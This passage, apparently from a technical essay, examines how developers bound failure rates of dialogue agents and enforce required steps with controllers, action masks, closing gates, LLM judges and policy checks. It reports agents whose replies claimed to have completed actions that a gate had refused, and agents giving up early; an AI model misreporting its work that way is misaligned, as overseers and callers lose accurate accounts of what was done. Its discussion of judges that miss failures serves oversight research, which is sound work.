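Where proof is impossible, testing can at least limit how often failures occur. Suppose the student fails in a share p of calls, and the developer tests it on n calls drawn independently from the same population. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. For large n, this falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. If the developer sees no failures, they can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about

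3/n

After 200 clean calls, the student may still fail in up to 1.5% of calls. Showing that it fails in at most 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean calls. If failures do occur, the developer needs more:

| Failures seen in n calls | Upper limit on the failure rate | Calls needed to show at most 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 7,800 |

The aviation case shows that a system can pass a statistical test and still fail dangerously. In Bak and Tran's simulations of aircraft approaching each other vertically, about one encounter in 21 million ended in a collision. At that rate, about 93% of batches of 1.5 million encounters would contain no collision. From such a batch, a tester could correctly conclude that collisions occur in at most two encounters per million, but the system could still turn a drone into another aircraft's path.

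Like the bound from imitation theory, this one is much weaker for small groups. If one caller in a thousand refuses the allergy question, 3,000 random calls will include about three such callers. If the student handles all three correctly, that is still consistent with a failure rate as high as 63% in that group. To show that the student fails with at most 1% of them, the developer needs about 300 such callers, which means simulating them deliberately or making 300,000 random calls.

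The calculation also assumes that the developer tests one finished student once. Suppose a team trains 20 versions, each of which fails in 1.5% of calls, and tests each on 200 calls. Each version has about a 5% chance of a perfect score, so if their results are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. A team that deploys that version and quotes its score will claim a failure rate of at most 1.5% with far more confidence than the evidence supports. The same problem arises when developers fix a student's errors and test it again on the same calls. They should keep a fresh set of calls for the final test.

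### Scripts, simulated callers and model judges

The 3/n rule needs independent calls from real callers, which few tests of dialogue systems use. Many use scripts instead. A team might run each of ten scripts twenty times and report 200 clean calls. If the student always behaves the same way on a given script, the 200 calls amount to only ten observations, and the limit on the failure rate is about 26% instead of 1.5%. Even the 26% limit assumes that the scripts are a random sample of what callers do, but someone usually chose them, often with the controller's rules in mind.

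Simulated callers can provide thousands of different conversations, but the resulting limit on the failure rate applies only to callers who behave like the simulated ones. Even with physical systems, the measured failure rate depends heavily on how testers choose their cases. The ACAS Xu networks allowed a near-collision in about one encounter in 6,900 in the 2018 simulations, but in about one in 88,000 in Bak and Tran's random encounters at equal height. Both figures can be correct because Bak and Tran left out sensor noise and chose starting positions and speeds differently.

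Somebody also has to decide whether each call was a failure, and developers often give this job to a language model. If the judge catches only a share s of the real omissions, a test in which it reports none supports a limit of

3/(s × n)

If a judge catches half of the neural agent's failures, finding none in 3,000 calls shows only that the failure rate is at most 0.2%. The judge may be less accurate on the calls where the agent fails, since a remark about allergies that confused the agent could also lead the judge to record that the agent had asked about them. If the judge takes its list of required items from a specification that leaves one out, it will never detect when the agent omits that item.

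False alarms can hide real failures. If a student omits an item in 0.1% of calls and the judge wrongly flags another 1%, a test of 3,000 calls will produce about 33 flagged transcripts, of which only three are real failures. A person can read all 33, but a developer who dismisses them as noise will miss those three.

To measure how often a judge misses omissions, a developer can take 300 complete transcripts, delete the allergy exchange from each and count how many the judge flags. If it flags all 300, it probably misses at most 1% of such omissions. Natural omissions may be harder to spot than clean deletions, so the developer should also include transcripts in which the caller mentions allergies but the student never asks about them.

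## Comparisons with the controller left in place

If other software could stop a clinic's student model from hanging up too early, the clinic would have less need for thousands of test calls to check whether it does. In many dialogue systems, a neural model chooses most of what to say while explicit rules control a few decisions. Experiments with these hybrids show how much protection the rules add and how often some hand-written controllers went wrong.

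### Masking forbidden actions

Williams and Zweig (2016), in *End-to-end LSTM-based dialog control optimized with supervised and reinforcement learning*, built an early hybrid that places phone calls from a company directory. A recurrent network gives a probability to each of 14 actions, such as asking which number to use. The developer's code then rules out actions that aren't possible yet, such as dialling before the system has a number. It does this with an action mask, which sets their probabilities to zero and scales up the others so that they add up to 1.

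Suppose the clinic's student is about to close the call with two items still open. It gives "goodbye" a probability of 90%, "ask about allergies" 8% and "ask for the emergency contact" 2%. Masking the goodbye raises the other two to 80% and 20%. The student can't close the call at that point, however badly it was trained.

A mask doesn't help the network choose among the remaining actions. After training on 20 example dialogues, Williams and Zweig's network got over 90% of turns right but only about half of the dialogues completely right. The dialogues averaged seven turns, so at 90% accuracy per turn, independent errors would leave about 48% of them (0.9⁷) completely right.

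*Hybrid Code Networks* (Williams, Asadi and Zweig, 2017) develops the design further and gives banking as a case where hand-written constraints are essential, because a customer must log in before seeing account information. A mask can enforce an ordering rule like this directly. But like the approved catalogue in the debt-collection study, it only limits which actions the model can take and cannot require any.

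### Controllers that were often wrong

Williams and colleagues also evaluated a real hand-written controller. They took logs from Microsoft's text-based customer support, where support professionals had written the rules, and labelled each turn with the most appropriate of the system's existing actions. The controller chose the labelled action at every turn in 64.9% of the test conversations about forgotten passwords and 42.1% of those about account access. A network without hand-written rules did better after training on about 30 conversations.

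The controller then generated training dialogues in which customers gave only the expected answers. Adding these to the real conversations helped the network a lot with account access, which has a large flowchart. The real conversations already included people's corrections of the controller's mistakes, so the network learned from the controller without copying all its faults.

These figures don't measure coverage. A controller can be proven to ask every question on its list and still give the wrong advice.

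Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Aware Dropout DQN for Safe and Efficient On-line Dialogue Policy Learning*, used hand-written rules as a temporary teacher for a neural network. Their three rules for recommending restaurants succeeded in 69.5% of simulated dialogues. The student network learned from rewards and could take the rules' choice instead of its own. To estimate its confidence, it made each decision 32 times with random parts switched off and counted how often the most common choice came up. As its average confidence over recent dialogues rose, it used the rules less often, and eventually not at all. By the end, it succeeded in 75.1% of dialogues.

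This would be a risky way to protect the clinic's guarantee. Thousands of ordinary calls could raise the student's average confidence enough to remove the rules before it had ever handled a caller who refuses two questions. Checking confidence at every turn would be safer, but a student can be wrong even when its confidence is high.

Chen and colleagues also used a trained student to improve the rules. They looked at where its decisions differed from the rules, then added one rule and revised another. The new rules succeeded in 75.3% of dialogues, close to the student's 76.7%. So developers can sometimes get most of a neural model's advantage while keeping a controller whose logic they can read.

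### A controller that handles most turns itself

In *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents* (October 2026), Vatsa and Eiers tested a design they call a Bellman language model, in which the language model acts only when the controller can't determine what to do. Their main test was the telecom part of τ²-bench, a benchmark with simulated customers. A customer's phone may have several faults, and the agent has to fix them all. Skipping the check for a real fault usually means failing the task, so success is a closer measure of coverage here than in most benchmarks.

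The system handles each turn as follows.

1. Simple rules update a short record, which includes the kind of problem, whether it is fixed and which check comes next.
2. If the record settles what to do, the controller sends a prepared message or uses a tool, without calling the model.
3. Otherwise, the language model writes the turn.
4. If the model tries to hand the customer to a person while checks remain and nothing prevents a fix, the controller blocks the hand-off. It lists the checks not yet made and asks the model again. It does this at most three times per conversation, and then lets the hand-off through.

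An algorithm, rather than a person, set this controller's order of checks, based on how common each fault was and how many turns each check took. But the order made little difference. On one set of 114 tasks, the system solved 102 with the calculated order, 103 with the order in the troubleshooting guide and 97 with a random order. Vatsa and Eiers attribute the gain to making every relevant check and not giving up early.

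On the last of three such test sets, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 33 of 114 tasks alone and 109 with the controller. In 73 of its 81 failures alone, it gave up early, handing the customer over when the controller would still have had something to try. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, solved 110 tasks alone and 112 with the controller.

After being trained to imitate 207 of Opus's successful conversations, the Qwen model solved 100 of the same 114 tasks. Imitation therefore achieved most of the improvement, but the imitator failed 14 tasks and the model with the controller failed 5, a difference that is only just statistically significant. The imitator had copied Opus, and its prompt still contained the benchmark's instructions, so the result doesn't show how well a model would copy the controller itself.

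The controller's advantage also depends on the task. Similar controllers did not improve performance on two retail benchmarks, where the model alone already solved most tasks.

### Advice and enforcement

A controller can also offer advice and leave the decision to the model. In an earlier experiment, Vatsa and Eiers had a controller suggest when a coding agent should stop working, and the agent followed 6.5% of the suggestions. In a later version, the controller stopped the agent directly, which cut token use by 36.5% without a significant change in success. But enforcement also carries out a controller's bad decisions, and more than half of this saving came from 12 runs abandoned at the first step.

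Detailed advice worked better in telecom. On the second test set, the Qwen model solved 31 tasks alone, 69 with the list of checks in its prompt, and 99 when the prompt also contained the exact wording of every message. The controller's total was slightly higher, at 102.

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, compared advice with enforcement more directly. They gave an agent a simulated project, such as buying equipment. The user asks for steps out of order, cancels one and sometimes mentions work that is already finished. The agent must do each valid step once, repeat a step only when explicitly ordered to, and decline all other requests. One mistake fails the whole project. The table below gives results on ten-step projects for a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model without step-by-step reasoning.

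| What the agent had besides the project plan | Projects without a mistake |
|---|---|
| The conversation so far | 38% |
| An accurate checklist as well | 55% |
| An instruction at each turn, such as "already done" | 84% |
| The same instructions, and a gate that refuses invalid actions | 98% |

Even with a checklist that marked a step as done, the agent often did it again. Reasoning raised the first three scores to 80%, 80% and 88%, but lowered the score with the gate slightly, to 95%. The gap between the last two rows also depends on strict scoring, which counts a step as repeated if the agent quotes the step's reference code while declining to repeat the step. When Zhang and colleagues excused such cases, the gap was no longer significant.

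The gate's high score is weak evidence about the model behind it, because a program that tried to carry out every request without keeping track of anything would have succeeded in 99% of projects with the same gate.

### A closing gate for the clinic

The clinic could let its student run the whole call but put a gate in front of the goodbye:

```
when the student tries to say goodbye:
    if no item is open: let it say goodbye
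    else: block the goodbye, list the open items,
          and have the student try again
```

The controller's proof also applies to the gate. If the record closes an item only after the system has asked about it, no call can reach the goodbye before the system has asked every question. This holds for any student, even an untrained one.

However, the gate can't make the student ask the missing question. The student might keep trying to say goodbye, or make small talk until the caller hangs up. To prevent this, the clinic can have the controller take over after two blocked goodbyes, or after several turns without progress, and ask the open questions itself in fixed sentences. The controller asks each question at most three times, so the call must end. This restores the original guarantee, as long as the caller stays on the line and the record is correct.

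A retry limit that eventually lets the goodbye through gives a weaker result. Suppose the student tries to close early in 5% of calls and ignores each challenge 20% of the time, independently. With a limit of three challenges, it succeeds in 0.2³ = 0.8% of those calls, or 4 in every 10,000 calls overall. But its errors may not be independent. If it ignores every challenge in a tenth of the early closings, for example because something the caller said leads it to treat the call as finished, the total rises to more than 50 in 10,000.

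Vatsa and Eiers's limit of three challenges also applies to the whole conversation, so a student that skips several questions could use them all on the first few. The limit is reasonable in telecom, where the customer is then transferred to a person who can continue the work. The clinic could likewise transfer the caller to a receptionist, with a list of the open items.

A wrong record breaks the guarantee even without a retry limit. For example, if the program misreads the remark about a cousin's penicillin allergy, the gate lets the student close without asking. Requiring a question before an item can close prevents this error, but software then has to recognise the student's questions. In Vatsa and Eiers's tests, about 10% of the checks their rules recorded had not been made. A record inferred from the model's activations, as in Dokme and Heck's State-Action Controller, can also be wrong.

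If the clinic's student skips the allergy question in 2% of calls, and the record wrongly shows the question as asked in 10% of those, then 20 callers in 10,000 are never asked it, compared with 200 without the gate. The improvement could be smaller if the same confusing remark misleads both the student and the record.

Small errors in a record can greatly reduce success. When Zhang and colleagues deliberately added an average of 0.8 errors per project to theirs, success fell from 98% to 72%. In another test, a language model reworded the users' requests. The program that matched requests to steps then made errors on only about 2.3% of turns, but success with the gate fell from 100% to 78%. Agents that had only the conversation or the checklist did no worse with the new wording.

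The clinic has an advantage here because one of its two possible errors is much worse than the other. Wrongly marking an item closed can lead to an omission, while wrongly marking it open leads only to a repeated question. The developer should therefore have the program leave an item open whenever it is unsure.

The gate must also act before the caller hears the goodbye. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with a smaller model, the gate refused 86 actions, but in 70 of these cases the agent's reply still read as though it had completed the action. A clinic caller who hears "You're all set, goodbye" will hang up, even if the software is keeping the line open. When the gate notified the agent of the refusal within the same turn, none of the agent's replies made this false claim.

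### Compliance checks before each action

Other recent systems check an agent's actions against a company's written policy. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to turn the policy into rules in advance. During the conversation, an ordinary program applies these rules before each tool call. It relies on tool results and the user's own words, so the agent can't get permission by claiming that the user has agreed.

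With the checks, the share of changes to bookings and other records that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on τ²-bench's airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on its retail tasks. The airline agent made only a third as many changes, but it completed 47.6% of its tasks, compared with 39.2% without the checks, and was significantly more likely to succeed several times in a row. The success rate on retail tasks hardly changed.

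Rules of this kind can also make a task impossible. For example, the language model turned a policy that agents must identify the customer first into a rule that blocked every tool until they had done so, including the two tools that identify customers. Yu and colleagues' program detects and repairs such rules automatically, but it checks each rule separately, so two rules could still block each other.

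*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a similar benefit from simple hand-written checks, which raised GPT-4o-mini's success on the airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%. However, it warns that such checks don't guarantee success.

Checks on tool calls don't control what an agent says. To use them as a closing gate, the clinic would have to make ending the call a tool and prevent the student from saying goodbye except through that tool.

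*PolicyGuide* (2026) comes closer to the coverage guarantee by defining compliance as both completing the required steps and avoiding forbidden ones. A separate verifier tracks the workflow, including several requests at once, and guides the agent through the remaining steps. This raised the rate of success on all four attempts at a task by an average of 20 percentage points.

### When a language model chooses the branches

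The main evidence against external control comes from a study of in-context prompting that Dennis and colleagues published in April 2026. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the travel, Zoom and insurance flowcharts with and without an external controller. With the controller, LangGraph tracked the current step and gave the model instructions for that step only. Without it, the model had the whole flowchart in its prompt and managed the conversation itself. The table shows the share of 200 conversations per task that failed. Sonnet was the judge, and the standard for failure was the same as for the compiled agents.

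| | Travel | Zoom support | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph orchestrator | 24% | 9% | 17% |
| Whole flowchart in the prompt | 11.5% | 0.5% | 5% |

A second judge, GPT-4.1, also gave the prompted model higher task-success scores on all three. The orchestrated agent sometimes ended a conversation before meeting the customer's needs, and in one case it asked the same question three times before presenting any options.

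This orchestrator used Sonnet to choose the branch at each decision point, whereas the clinic controller decides whether to close by checking its list, which takes no judgement. If Sonnet wrongly classified the customer's information as complete, the orchestrator moved on and gave the agent instructions for the wrong step.

The experiment therefore compares two ways of using a language model's judgement. It suggests that a strong model follows a procedure better when given all of it, but doesn't test whether a deterministic controller would do worse. Some orchestrators, then, provide no coverage guarantee, so developers who replace them with a trained model don't lose one.

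Developers can combine a full prompt with a gate. Zhang and colleagues tested agents that had the written rules in their prompts and software that could refuse their actions, as did Yu and colleagues. A clinic could likewise give its student the whole procedure in its prompt and use a gate to enforce only the condition for closing.

### Cost, naturalness and revision

A closing gate costs almost nothing to run, but it doesn't save money because the model still writes every turn. Vatsa and Eiers's controller sent most messages itself, which cut the cost of using Opus from $0.49 to $0.012 per conversation on their last test set. At that rate, a controller that costs $1,000 to build pays for itself after about 2,100 conversations. Compiled agents saved more, but on different tasks and against a different baseline.

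Dennis and colleagues' orchestrator was also cheaper than the full prompt, at $0.17 per insurance conversation compared with $0.22. It called the model more often, but the prompted model had to process the entire flowchart at every turn.

The evidence on naturalness is weak. The Sonnet judge gave the prompted model a perfect 5.00 on all three tasks and the orchestrated one between 4.58 and 4.84. GPT-4.1 scored the two almost equally, so Sonnet may have preferred the style it writes in when no controller directs it. Vatsa and Eiers's controller asks for one check at a time, which made conversations a little longer. Customers sent Opus an average of 31.5 messages with the controller and 28.2 without it.

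Explicit rules are easier to revise. If the clinic adds a sixth question, the developer can add it to the controller's list, and the proof still holds. Changing a prompt is just as quick but gives no proof. Retraining takes longer. Vatsa and Eiers needed 4.4 hours on one GPU to fine-tune their Qwen model, and a clinic would also have to repeat its test calls, since training on the new question could change how the student handles the old ones.

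Controllers also need maintenance. Vatsa and Eiers built three versions of theirs. Each new version fixed the most common failure of the previous one, and failed tasks fell from 20 to 12 to 5 out of 114. Most of the remaining failures came from misreading the conversation or carrying out a step incorrectly.
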